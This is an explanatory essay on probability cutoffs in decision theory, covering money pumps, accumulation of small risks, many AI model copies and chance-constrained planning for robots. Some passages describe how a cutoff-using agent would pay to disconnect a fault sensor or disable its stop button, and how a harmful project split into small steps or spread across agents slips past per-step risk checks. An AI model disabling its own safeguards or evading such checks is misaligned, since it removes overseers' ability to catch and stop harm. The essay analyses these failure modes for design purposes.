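The pump also works with gains, where it can cost the agent much more. Suppose an agent with Buffon's cutoff of 1/10,000 can choose between $50 and a ticket with exactly that chance of winning $1 million. It values the ticket at $100, so it prefers the ticket. Now suppose it has a 90% chance of receiving the $50, and if it does, someone will offer it the ticket in exchange. It would accept, so its overall chance of winning the million is 0.9 in 10,000, which is below the cutoff and which it therefore values at zero. It would pay up to $45, the value of a 90% chance of $50, to have the later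 offer withdrawn, although it could turn that offer down.

A baseline version of stochastic discounting can avoid the first pump if the agent treats what it already holds as the baseline. Switching from B mixed with C to A mixed with C brings a 1% chance of gaining a million dollars and a 1% chance of losing $1. The agent ignores both chances, and the tie-breaker favours A. But Kosonen points out that the agent loses this protection if the seller offers it the mixture instead of letting it start with one.

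### Paying not to know

The same preferences can arise without a seller. Suppose an agent runs a machine that earns $1 a day. On 2% of days, a sensor reports a fault. If the agent then keeps the machine running, the machine is equally likely to earn the usual $1 or to wreck a $1 million plant. If the agent stops the machine, it earns nothing that day.

When the sensor reports a fault, the agent stops the machine. But each morning, before the reading, it values the plan of stopping for faults at 98 cents and the plan of never stopping at 99 cents. So it would pay up to about a cent a day to have the sensor disconnected, even though without the sensor the plant has only a 50% chance of surviving 69 days.

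An expected utility maximizer never has a reason to pay to avoid free information, provided that nobody else reacts to its having the information, because it can always do what it would have done without it. The discounting agent could also ignore the sensor, but it knows that it won't. If the sensor reports a fault, the probability of disaster rises from 1% to 50%, far above the cutoff, and the agent will then do something that it now considers a mistake.

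Disabling the stop button would serve the agent just as well as disconnecting the sensor. Kosonen describes adding an option at the start of the pump that lets the agent fix its later choice in advance. The agent would commit itself to keeping B, and so to an even chance of losing a million dollars, when it could have lost nothing. Both Kosonen's case and the machine suggest that an agent with a cutoff may consider its own safeguards worse than having none.

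### Looking only at the next step

An agent that chose myopically, treating each offer as if it were the last, would escape the original pump. It would have no reason to pay half a cent for a mixture it already had, and if it later received B, it would exchange B for A. An expected utility maximizer would do the same.

A seller can defeat this agent by reversing the pump. Suppose the agent starts with a 90% chance of receiving the $1 million ticket. Its chance of winning is then less than 1/10,000, so it considers its position worthless. It therefore agrees to pay the seller $1 to swap that position for a 90% chance of $50. If the agent receives the $50, the seller offers the ticket in exchange, and the agent accepts. Over the whole sequence, the agent has paid $1 for the same 90% chance of the ticket that it started with.

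Kosonen also describes a case called Discounter's Ruin, in which every step is acceptable but the whole series is not. Suppose an agent ignores only probabilities below 0.01. If it wins one gamble, it may exchange its winnings for the next.

| Gamble | With probability 0.01 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gain $10 | Lose 1 cent |
| Second | Gain $10,000 | Lose $10 |
| Third | Gain $10,000,000 | Lose $10,000 |

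The second gamble is worth about $90, so the agent gives up its $10 for it. The third is worth about $90,000, so it gives up its $10,000 too. By accepting all three, it takes a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million and will otherwise lose money. It would have refused the same chance as a single gamble, because it would have ignored the possibility of winning. Adding more gambles of the same kind can make the chance of winning arbitrarily small, so a myopic agent with a cutoff can end up taking the kind of long shot that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

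Looking ahead prevents this, but it has the strange effect of making the agent's first choice depend on whether the number of gambles is odd or even. The agent would accept the last gamble if it got that far. Accepting the second-to-last gamble would therefore give it a 1 in 10,000 chance of the final prize, a chance it would ignore, so it would refuse. Since it knows it will stop there, it can treat the gamble before that as an ordinary 1% chance and accept. The choices keep alternating back to the first gamble, which the agent accepts if the number of gambles is odd and refuses if it is even.

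### Sticking to a plan

A resolute agent makes a plan and follows it unless something unexpected happens, even if it would choose differently without the plan. It could plan to refuse both of the seller's offers and keep its half cent.

That may be tolerable when only gains are at stake, since it means keeping $50 instead of exchanging it for a ticket. When the pump involves a loss, the agent has to keep B even after an unfavorable draw. In the machine example, the agent would leave the sensor connected, read the fault report and carry on.

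Defenders of resolute choice can reply that a decision that looks unreasonable by itself may still be reasonable as part of the best plan. Kosonen answers that this decision is too extreme for that defence, because the loss can be arbitrarily large and nearly certain. If B had a 99% chance of the loss, the mixture would have a 1.98% chance of it, still below the 2% cutoff. The agent would value that mixture at 98.02 cents, slightly more than the alternative, so it would plan to accept the near-certain loss in the unlikely event that it received B.

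In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resoluteness and rejects all of them as replies to money pumps. On one account, the agent follows its earlier plan while preferring not to, and so chooses against everything it cares about at that moment. On another, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. But if an agent needs new preferences to avoid exploitation, that counts against its old ones.

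The agent might instead make itself unable to deviate from its plan. This is easy to imagine in software, but Gustafsson argues that it adds an option that wasn't in the original problem. Even if the option exists, it may have a downside, and if the downside is large enough, the agent will do better to pay the seller. Finally, the agent might care about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since the reasons for adopting the plan may no longer apply by the time of the later choice.

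### Rules against exploitable plans

A designer could add a rule that refers directly to exploitation, starting from self-regulation, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed for agents with cyclic preferences. A self-regulating agent avoids any option if its own later choices would then lead to a result it now considers unacceptable. Kosonen adapts this rule to sequences involving chance by applying it to plans. The adapted rule gives no guidance in the Independence Money Pump, because the only plan the agent finds acceptable at the start is to refuse both offers, and it will not follow that plan whether it pays or refuses.

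A narrower rule forbids the agent to pay for a plan that it could keep for free. This rule stops the original pump. The agent refuses to pay the half cent and, if it receives B, trades B for A, so it doesn't have to commit to a terrible gamble.

Kosonen defeats this rule with a three-way version of the pump. With the earlier numbers, the agent starts with a 90% chance of the $1 million ticket, which it considers worthless. The seller offers a 90% chance of $50 for $1 if the agent will later be able to exchange the $50 for the ticket, or for $2 if it won't. The agent knows that it would make the exchange, so it pays $2. It didn't already have the chance of $50, so it has obeyed the rule, but it has paid twice as much as necessary.

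The designer could broaden the rule to forbid paying more for any plan that is available for less. The agent then refuses both offers and keeps its 90% chance of the ticket. It values this less than the forbidden $2 deal, which it considers worth $43. Kosonen finds it hard to justify a rule that forbids the overpriced plan but allows one the agent values even less.

A seller can also get around both rules by slightly changing the odds. Suppose that in the original pump, paying half a cent also reduces the chance of the million-dollar loss by one in a trillion. The agent is no longer paying for exactly what it already had, so neither rule applies, and it pays half a cent for a reduction worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

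### What a money pump proves

One defence of the agent is that it could not really have kept its mixture for free. Given its preferences, it would have exchanged B for A, so it could really choose only between A mixed with C and the mixture it paid for. Kosonen replies that the money pump is an argument against those preferences, so the fact that they left the agent no better option does not defend it.

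That reply still relies on disputed principles. One is that what is rational at each choice depends only on what can still happen, which defenders of resolute choice deny. Another is that the agent can predict its later choices by reasoning backwards. Some money-pump arguments have needed a strong form of this principle, under which an agent expects to choose rationally even after acting irrationally.

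Elga and Gustafsson (2026) do without that stronger assumption in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. They focus on people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, but part of their argument is more general. They argue that an agent is open to a money pump if it prefers X to Y but knows that, whatever the answer to some question turns out to be, it will then consider Y at least as good as X. The agent with the machine fits this description. In the morning it prefers never stopping to stopping for faults. If the sensor reports a fault, it will prefer to stop, and if the sensor reports no fault, the two plans have the same result.

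Independence is also the most disputed of the relevant axioms. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial, and many sensible people violate independence. In an example from Gustafsson, based on a case by the economist Maurice Allais, someone prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a two-in-three chance of getting the option with the same prize from the first pair, and otherwise nothing.

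Gustafsson thinks such preferences are irrational too, but even someone who disagrees can accept Kosonen's argument against discounting. People with Allais's preferences can avoid the money pump by being resolute, and at worst this requires them to take an even chance of $3 million over a certain $1 million. For an agent with a cutoff, being resolute may require accepting almost certain disaster. Kosonen does say, however, that much of the discussion of independence also applies to other theories that violate it.

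Expected utility maximizers can also be vulnerable to money pumps. Kosonen cites work by the philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showing that agents with unbounded utility violate versions of independence for infinitely many outcomes, which exposes them to pumps. Other pumps use infinitely many trades, although Gustafsson argues that an expected utility maximizer can avoid those by looking ahead. The pump against a discounter is more troubling for a designer because it needs only two offers and a few outcomes.

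Kosonen finds the preference for B mixed with C unacceptable even if nobody exploits it, because the agent would keep that preference however large the loss. A committed discounter could answer that this objection begs the question, since the purpose of the rule is to ignore improbable losses. That reply is fair for the mixture but less convincing as a defence of disconnecting the sensor, because the agent knows that it would want to act on the sensor's report.

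### Would a software agent meet one?

A true money pump requires the agent to know the whole sequence in advance, since a seller who knows more than the buyer can cheat anyone. Few real agents know their future offers this completely. An agent that didn't foresee the exchange of B for A would refuse to pay the half cent, so better foresight makes this pump more likely to work.

The seller also has to know roughly where the cutoff is and offer a large enough prize. With Buffon's cutoff, a chance at $1 million is enough to make the agent give up $45. With Monton's cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, a ticket near the cutoff would have to offer more than $100 quadrillion for the agent to prefer it to $50. Nobody could pay that, so the seller would need the agent to believe in something like the mugger's magic powers.

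People don't usually stay in a money pump for long. Gustafsson suggests that those who change their preferences to escape have learned the lesson of the argument. A program with a fixed cutoff won't change its preferences unless its designer has provided for it, and the same pump should work on every copy of the program. A developer could watch for repeated losses and block the trades, though the small payments in the first pump might be hard to distinguish from ordinary transaction costs.

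The case of the machine with the sensor is more likely to arise, because it requires no seller and no enormous prize. Agents regularly decide whether to run a test, keep a monitor switched on or leave themselves a way to stop. If the probability of danger is below an agent's cutoff before a test but would be above it after a bad result, the agent may decide it is better off without the test.

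## One large risk split into many small ones

An agent that ignores risks below a probability cutoff may take the same small risk many times, ignoring it each time, even when the repetition makes an accident likely. Pruss considers this the biggest objection to discounting small probabilities.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent takes a risk n times, each time with a probability p of an accident, and the accidents are independent. The probability of avoiding an accident every time is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one accident is

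1 − (1 − p)^n

If an accident has a probability of 0.0001 on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 63% over 10,000 occasions and 99.3% over 50,000. An agent with a cutoff slightly above 0.0001 ignores the risk on every occasion, even though an accident is likely over the whole series.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses seat belts. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so it makes sense to treat wearing a belt as a general commitment instead of recalculating for each trip. Spread over 50,000 trips, the risk is about one in five million per trip, so an agent using any cutoff proposed before Monton's would ignore it.

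The agent also has little reason to choose safer methods, as in Barrington's vaccine case. Suppose one method has a 9 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident and another has a 9 in 10 million chance. Over 10,000 uses, the first has a 59% chance of causing at least one accident and the second has less than a 1% chance. With Buffon's cutoff of 1/10,000, the agent ignores both risks at each use and chooses the first method if that method is even a cent cheaper.

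The formula doesn't apply if the risks share a cause. Suppose a factory has 10,000 valves, each with a 1/10,000 chance of failing this year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If they can fail only through a shared design fault that makes them all fail together, the chance is 1/10,000. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Even without knowing how the risks are related, an engineer can say that the chance of at least one failure is no more than n × p.

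Kosonen imagines a googolplex of people who all meet Pascal's mugger and pay him. Their chances of a reward don't accumulate, because they all depend on whether he has magical powers. The probability that anybody receives the reward is still tiny, so an agent that discounts tiny probabilities can still ignore it.

A single act can also spread one large risk over many people. In a case that Kosonen calls Celebratory Gunfire, someone fires into the air at a celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Suppose there is an even chance that the falling bullet hits someone in a crowd of 100,000. Each person's risk is then 1 in 200,000. Buffon's cutoff ignores a risk that small, so the shot is a good prospect for every individual. But the crowd as a whole faces an even chance of a serious injury in exchange for a few seconds of excitement.

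Kosonen concludes that discounters must reject *ex ante* Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if it is a better prospect for everyone. This matters for how a designer sets up the calculation, because an agent that assessed the shot separately for each person would fire, while one that assessed the crowd's total risk would not.

### Isaacs's objection and the reply

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that agents who neglect small enough probabilities will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. Suppose a button pays one cent and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing whoever presses it. An agent with Buffon's cutoff ignores the risk of death, so it presses the button. After 500,000 presses it would have $5,000, but it has a 99.3% chance of dying before then.

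According to Kosonen, Nicholas Smith and Monton reply that when one agent faces a series of relevantly similar choices, it should judge them together and not discount the risk if the total probability is above the cutoff. The agent would then see the 500,000 presses as a 99.3% chance of death and refuse to start.

In Pruss's more precise version, the agent clips the best and worst results of a whole policy instead of those of each decision. Suppose a task has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, and the agent clips the most extreme 1/10,000 of the probability at each end. It ignores the disaster when it considers doing the task once. But a policy of doing the task 10,000 times has a 0.995% chance of at least one disaster, so the agent counts one disaster at that probability. It still ignores the possibility of two or more, which has a probability of about 1 in 20,000. The expected number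 of disasters under the policy is 0.01 and the agent's clipped figure is 0.00995, so it takes account of 99.5% of the expected harm.

The reply therefore brings the agent close to maximizing expected utility whenever a series is long enough. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao uses the same observation to argue against risk-averse rules in general. If agents let the whole series guide each choice, all but the most risk-averse will want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

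The cutoff still has a use, since some small chances arise only once. But Pruss thinks everyone should assign a non-negligible probability to eternal life. Over an eternity, an agent that kept refusing the same small chance of a gigantic benefit would almost certainly miss out on infinite value, so the policy-level rule tells it to accept. The same reasoning would benefit a mugger who could make his offers independent of one another.

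When an agent judges choices together, adding one more can also change its verdict on all the others. Suppose each choice earns $1 and carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion. A series of 100 such choices has a total risk just below Buffon's cutoff of 1/10,000, so the agent ignores the loss and values the series at $100. Adding one more choice takes the total above the cutoff, and the agent expects to lose about $100,900. An expected utility maximizer would refuse even the first choice, which has an expected loss of $999.

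### Which choices belong together

Whether the reply works depends on which choices count as similar. Driving without a seat belt and cycling without a helmet are different activities, but both risk death. If the agent groups choices by activity, it can ignore the risk from each of a hundred activities and still face a large total risk. If it groups them by the harm they might cause, almost everything that could kill someone belongs to one group. The total risk for that group is nearly always above the cutoff, so the agent can hardly ever ignore a risk to life.

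The period over which an agent adds up risks matters as much as how it groups them. With the $1 billion risk, an agent that plans 100 choices ahead will always find that the total probability is just below the cutoff. It could make 100 choices a day for 30 years and never count the possible loss, even though it would be about 67% likely to have suffered one by then. An agent that plans for its whole life has to know how long its life will be and what offers it will receive.

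Kosonen notes that the reply assumes rational agents can commit to future choices. Suppose an agent resolves never to press Isaacs's button, then gets one last chance to press it. The risk from that press alone is below the cutoff, so the agent will press unless it sticks to a plan it no longer has any other reason to follow. As the previous section described, a resolute agent can end up accepting an almost certain disaster.

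If the agent can't foresee its choices, it could keep a running total of the risks it has ignored. It would ignore small risks until the total reached the cutoff, then count every later one in full. The chance of an accident from all the ignored risks together could never exceed the cutoff, because of the upper limit n × p. Engineers use a similar device called a risk budget.

The drawback is that the agent would treat identical choices differently depending on how many it had already made. Once it had used up its allowance, it would also count every probability, however small, including that of the mugger keeping his promise. An attacker could use up the allowance with a series of trivial risks, then make the enormous offer. Renewing the allowance every year would restore some protection, but it would limit only the risk ignored each year, which could still add up over a long life.

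### Splitting a project on purpose

A party who knows the cutoff can also arrange for risks to stay below it. Suppose a project has a probability P of causing serious harm, and its organizer divides it into n independent steps that are equally risky. Every step falls below a cutoff of t once

n > ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − t)

With Buffon's cutoff, a project with a 1% chance of harm needs 101 steps. One with a 50% chance needs 6,932, and one with a 99% chance needs 46,050. An agent that checks each step separately will carry out all of them. (The series of gambles in Discounter's Ruin worked the other way, by dividing a long shot into stages that were each likely enough to count.)

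A check on total risk catches this because splitting a project doesn't make it safer. The chance of completing every step without harm is the product of the chances for the separate steps, and that product is 1 − P however many steps there are. A check on each step compares only that step's risk with the cutoff and never combines the risks.

The steps of a real project are often not independent, since one step may do no harm unless somebody completes the others. The agent can still keep a useful running total of how much each step raises the probability of eventual harm. If 200 equal steps raise that probability from zero to 1%, each adds 0.00005, which is below Buffon's cutoff. But the total passes the cutoff at the third step, when 197 steps remain.

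The organizer can respond by hiding the total, for instance by giving the steps to different agents or waiting for a yearly allowance to renew. It may also be hard to recognize that two requests belong to the same project. A limit on total risk therefore works only if whoever applies it has records of all the steps and can tell which ones contribute to the same harm.

### When each agent ignores its own contribution

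Many agents can produce the same result without an organizer. Kosonen uses Parfit's term "each-we dilemmas" for cases in which each agent does better by a theory's standards but together they all do worse. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, these dilemmas can arise among agents who are perfectly altruistic and agree about what matters.

The asteroid defence systems described earlier are an example. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If all of them fire, the chance of stopping the asteroid is 99.3%. But no operator who uses state discounting with Buffon's cutoff will bear the small cost of firing.

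Applying the cutoff to outcomes instead of states doesn't prevent such dilemmas. In another of Kosonen's versions, many asteroids are approaching, each is very unlikely to hit, and each defence system can target only one. If there are 100,000 asteroids and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is 99.3%. But an operator who considers only the asteroid in range ignores it.

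Under tail discounting, the answer in the original case depends on what each operator expects the others to do. An operator who expects nobody else to fire ignores the 1 in 20,000 chance, because it lies in the best tail. But if the operator expects at least a few others to fire, the chance of survival is already above the cutoff, and the operator counts almost all of any further increase. So if the operators all expect the same thing of each other, whether firing or doing nothing, they all do it.

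An expected utility maximizer can see that firing is worthwhile without knowing what the others will do, because one 20,000th of the value of saving the Earth is far more than what it gives up by firing. People often defend voting in the same way, since a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election but would affect millions of people if it did. Kosonen points out that an agent can't use this defence if it ignores the chance of casting the deciding vote.

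### Judging by what the group achieves

Kosonen argues that a discounter can avoid these dilemmas only by accepting a principle called Collective Difference-Making. Under this principle, each agent takes other agents' choices into account and asks whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The agents could all lower their cutoffs until the dilemma disappears, or each could reason as if it faced everyone's choices one after another. The second approach extends Smith and Monton's reply from one agent to many.

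Kosonen applies this to donations meant to reduce the risk of an AI-driven catastrophe. By the estimates in the thesis, $10,000 might reduce the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, while $1 billion might reduce it by at least 1 in 100,000. A donor with a cutoff of one in a million would ignore the smaller reduction but not the larger one. But the principle matters only for cutoffs between the two reductions. A donor using Buffon's cutoff would ignore both, and one using Monton's would count both.

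It is not obvious why one agent should care about a probability that depends mostly on what others do. A commenter on *Summary* objects that a utilitarian compares the available options, and that "everyone fires" isn't an option for any single operator. Kosonen considers several answers. A group may have reasons to act that give each member a reason to do its part, or an agent may help bring about a result even if the result would have happened without it. Rule consequentialism, which recommends following the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences, would presumably also tell the operators to fire.

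Evidential decision theory offers another answer. It evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one chooses it. If the operators think alike, one operator's decision to fire is evidence that the others will fire too, so the chance of success given that decision may be well above the cutoff. This answer fails if the operators are too different for one operator's choice to be good evidence about the others' choices. The commenter finds evidential decision theory plausible, but doubts that such correlations make enough difference among agents on Earth alone.

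Someone also has to decide which agents belong to the group. Kosonen asks whether children, animals, aliens or AI systems count. Leaving anyone out can create a new dilemma. Suppose many planets each face an asteroid, and each has one defence system with a tiny chance of success. If the operators consider only their own planets, none of them fires and every planet is lost, even though at least one would probably survive if they all fired.

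Including everyone has the opposite problem, because a large enough group may leave almost no probability small enough to ignore. It also makes an agent's decision depend on the choices of strangers it can't affect, which violates separability. And an agent rarely knows how many others face similar choices. Kosonen describes an agent that thinks there is a tiny chance that countless others exist. Ignoring that chance seems right if the agent has already ignored it, because the group is then small, but counting it seems right once the agent has counted it and the group is large.

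Kosonen doesn't try to solve these problems, but argues that probability discounting fails to undermine concern for the far future whether or not Collective Difference-Making is plausible. If it is, donors can't dismiss their contributions as negligible. If it isn't, probability discounting is implausible too, because it leads to each-we dilemmas.

### Many copies of one model

Copies of a single AI model are an unusually clear case of agents that think alike. If they have the same cutoff and receive similar tasks, they will usually ignore the same risks, so one copy's choice is strong evidence of what the others will choose. The commenter's doubt therefore applies much less to them. The developer also chooses the rule for every copy at once, so it can decide whether all of them ignore a risk.

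The size of the deployment then determines how much harm a given cutoff allows. Suppose the copies together perform 100 million tasks a day, and each task has a risk of serious harm just below the cutoff. The table gives the average number of serious harms that would result from these ignored risks.

| Cutoff per task | Harms from ignored risks |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 (Buffon) | 10,000 a day |
| One in a million | 100 a day |
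| One in a billion | One every ten days |
| About 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | One every 55,000 years |

A developer could instead set a limit on the total risk and work out the cutoff from that. Keeping the combined probability of harm from ignored risks below 1/10,000 a year would require a cutoff of about 1 in 365 trillion per task, which is only about five times Monton's. The copies could still ignore Bostrom's mugger, but no test of a model's behaviour comes close to measuring probabilities that small. If each task were one message, OpenAI's replay method could miss behaviour that occurred almost 500 times a day.

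The copies could share a running total of the risks they take, which would also make it harder for someone to divide a harmful project among them. But each copy would have to add its risk to the total before acting. Otherwise, 1,000 copies could check the total at the same moment, each see room for one more small risk, and all act.

Copies are also likely to share causes of failure, like the valves with the common design fault. Suppose there is a 1/10,000 chance that a flaw in the model will make every copy delete its hospital's records on a certain date. If 10,000 hospitals each use one copy, the probability that at least one hospital loses its records is only 1/10,000, so under a limit on that probability, the flaw would count as far safer than 10,000 independent risks of the same size. The expected number of affected hospitals is one in both cases, but the shared flaw could make all 10,000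 lose their records on the same day.

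## Chance constraints in planning and control

Engineers who design planners for robots, aircraft and spacecraft already work with limits on total risk. Their main tool is the chance constraint, which requires a plan's probability of a specified failure to stay below a set bound. For a plan π and a bound Δ, the planner has to

maximize the expected reward of π, subject to P(failure at any point under π) ≤ Δ

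If the bound is 1%, for example, a delivery robot would take the fastest route with at most a 1% chance of a collision.

A chance constraint resembles a cutoff in that risk below the bound doesn't affect the choice. Unless the reward penalizes collisions, the robot will choose a route with a 0.9% risk over one with a 0.1% risk to save a second. But unlike an agent that applies a cutoff to each risk, the robot can't ignore unlikely failures one at a time, because it has to combine them to check whether the route meets the bound.

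A chance constraint doesn't stop an agent from pursuing improbable gains. If Pascal had a chance constraint against injury, he would still hand over his wallet, because the mugger's promise raises his expected reward and paying doesn't injure him. If the mugger instead threatened to injure him, and injury counted only as a failure and didn't also reduce his reward, Pascal would refuse to pay, because the threat's probability of 10^-16 is far below any practical bound.

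### From stock levels to robots

Charnes and Cooper introduced the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) as a way to plan over time under uncertainty. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they described how a planner can sometimes replace such a problem with an equivalent one with no random elements. Suppose weekly demand for heating oil follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 100. A company that wants at most a 1% chance of running out must stock at least 1,000 + 2.33 × 100 = 1,233 barrels, which is an ordinary constraint.

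A robot also often doesn't know what state it is in. Planners represent this uncertainty with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, which the robot updates after each observation. In *RAO*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived a way to calculate execution risk, the probability that a plan will violate its safety constraints from a given belief onwards. Their algorithm searches for the plan with the highest expected reward and abandons branches that are certain to be too risky. They demonstrated it on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents.

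If p is the chance of failing now and q is the chance of failing later after surviving the present step, the execution risk is

p + (1 − p) × q

If a plan takes a 1% risk now and a 2% risk later, its total risk is 2.98%. The best action now therefore depends on how much risk the rest of the plan will take. Ayton and Williams (2018) write in *Vulcan* that this dependence had limited earlier algorithms to problems with up to millions of states, unless they had strong heuristics to guide the search.

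Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, trained a neural network to estimate later risk, because simulating every possible future is slow. They tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance and underground storage of carbon dioxide, and found that it could reach a target level of safety without anyone tuning penalties for failure. But a strict bound on risk can leave the search with no acceptable action, so their algorithm adjusts the bound as it plans. A designer who needs a hard limit would have to check how far the bound can move.

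More recent planners can meet a range of bounds without retuning. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that chooses where a spacecraft should go to inspect another object without entering a forbidden zone around it. The agent's violation rate was at or below the requested bound in every test, and the strictest bound required no extra fuel or manoeuvres for the geometry tested.

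The meaning of such a bound depends on what the probability covers. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) offers a guarantee for robots whose exact dynamics are unknown, but the guarantee holds only on average over planning problems drawn from a single distribution. An average failure rate of 5% could therefore mean 1% on the easiest nine tenths of the problems and 41% on the rest.

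### Dividing the risk among the steps

A bound on the probability of failure at each step is much weaker than the same bound on the whole plan. If each step has an independent 1% chance of failure, a plan with 100 steps has about a 63% chance of failing at some point. Wang and Gros (2021) argue in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* that a bound on the whole mission is more meaningful, although bounds on individual steps are easier to handle.

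Fleming and Cannon observe in *Time-Average Constraints in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* that many control methods are really meant to limit how often violations occur on average over time. That makes sense for a building that may be slightly too warm 5% of the time, but not for a vehicle that cannot keep operating after a crash.

A planner can turn a bound on the whole plan into bounds on its steps with Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. If step i has a risk allowance of δᵢ, the plan meets its bound whenever

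δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

The probability of failing at least once is no greater than the sum of the failure probabilities at each step, even if the failures are not independent. With equal allowances, a 1% bound over 100 steps permits a risk of 1/10,000 at each step. This limit can be much stricter than necessary, because a car that drifts too close to a wall will often stay there for several steps, and each of those steps adds to the sum as a separate failure.

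If the failures are independent, the planner can avoid this slack by giving each step a weight of −ln(1 − p) and keeping the total weight below −ln(1 − Δ). Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the steps' probabilities of success. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) uses a similar transformation to handle chance constraints with a shortest-path algorithm.

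Equal allowances also waste risk because some steps are harder to make safe than others. Suppose a racing car has to pass two straights and a corner with a total risk of hitting the wall of at most 3%, and its position is uncertain by a standard deviation of 10 cm. With a 1% allowance for each part, it must aim to stay at least 23 cm from the wall throughout. But if the car keeps to the middle of the straights anyway, its risk is only 0.1% on each, which leaves 2.8% for the corner. It could then aim to pass 19 cm from the wall there and save time.

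In 2008, Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, presented an algorithm that finds such savings automatically:

1. Divide Δ equally among the constraints and find the best plan that respects these allowances.
2. Wherever the plan takes less risk than its allowance permits, reduce the allowance towards the risk it actually takes.
3. Share the freed risk equally among the constraints that are holding the plan back.
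4. Find the best plan again, and repeat until it stops improving.

No round can make the plan worse, because the previous plan still fits the new allowances. Ono and Williams compared the algorithm with two older methods, ellipsoidal relaxation and particle control, on 237 randomly generated problems, each with 10 time steps and a bound of 5%. Ellipsoidal relaxation replaces the constraint with a very cautious approximation, while particle control uses many random samples.

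| Method | Average control effort | Average computing time | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.091 | 0.33 seconds | 3.8% |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.350 | 0.05 seconds | Below 0.001% |
| Particle control | 0.096 | 212 seconds | 2.8% |

Risk allocation achieved nearly the same control effort as particle control in a fraction of the time. As intended, it also used much more of the permitted risk than ellipsoidal relaxation did. Choosing Δ carefully therefore matters more with a better optimizer. An operator who had casually set Δ to 5% and relied on the caution of ellipsoidal relaxation would see failures become thousands of times more common after switching to risk allocation.

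Some recent planners still divide the risk equally, including the one in *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026). Others allocate the risk while also choosing how strongly a vehicle should correct for disturbances. The planner in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) had 125 possible correction rules. In a test with one obstacle, its three versions took an average of 0.35 to 9.2 seconds to find each plan, compared with 224 seconds for an exhaustive search.

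### Why replanning can break the guarantee

Most robots revise their plans as they go. Suppose a drone sets out with a bound of 1%. There is a 5% chance of a strong gust, after which its plan has a 10% risk of failure. If there is no gust, the risk is 0.5%. The total is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.975%

so the plan is acceptable. If the gust comes, there may be no way to get the remaining risk below 1%, and a planner that insists on the original bound will find no plan at all. If the gust doesn't come, a planner that starts again with a fresh 1% allowance can choose a faster and riskier route. The probability of failure, as calculated at the start, then rises to 0.5% + 0.95% = 1.45%, although every plan the drone made in calm air met the 1% bound.

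Wang and Gros solve both problems by comparing the new plan with what remains of the old one. If the new plan is at least as safe from the current state, the original guarantee still holds. The drone may accept a 10% risk after the gust but only 0.5% in calm air. The planner can always satisfy this rule because it can keep the old plan. For more flexibility, the designer can make the first plan safer than required and let later plans gradually use up the difference.

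Others have proved related guarantees. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) also carries forward the probabilities that the previous plan achieved. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) shows that if its planner can solve the problem at the start, it can solve it at every later step. Barbosa and Löfberg have no such proof for their fast method and leave the question open.

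A planner can easily miscount the risk it has already taken. *PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) plans missions for a drone that recharges on a ground vehicle between flights. It limits the probability that the drone will run out of energy at any point in the mission, and adjusts the allowance whenever it replans. The formula subtracts the risk of later flights that are not part of the new plan, but not the risk of flights already made. With a 5% bound, a drone that has finished half its mission and replans the rest gets the full 5% again. The paper also assumes that travel times are independent, whereas a strong wind would probably slow several flights at once.

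Instead of replanning, a planner can decide in advance what to do after each possible observation. It may then need to remember more than its current state. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the choice of action depend on what has happened so far, because the constraint covers the whole path.

But a plan that satisfies its limit overall can require the agent to do something very dangerous after a bad observation. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker et al., 2023) gives the example of a rover choosing between two tunnels. The more rewarding tunnel has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would cause 10 units of damage. The rover's expected damage must not exceed 5, and its sensor is right 80% of the time. The best plan is to enter that tunnel whatever the sensor reports, which meets the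 limit because the expected damage is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. In half of all runs, the sensor reports rocks and the rover still goes in, even though its expected damage is now 8 and a safer tunnel is available.

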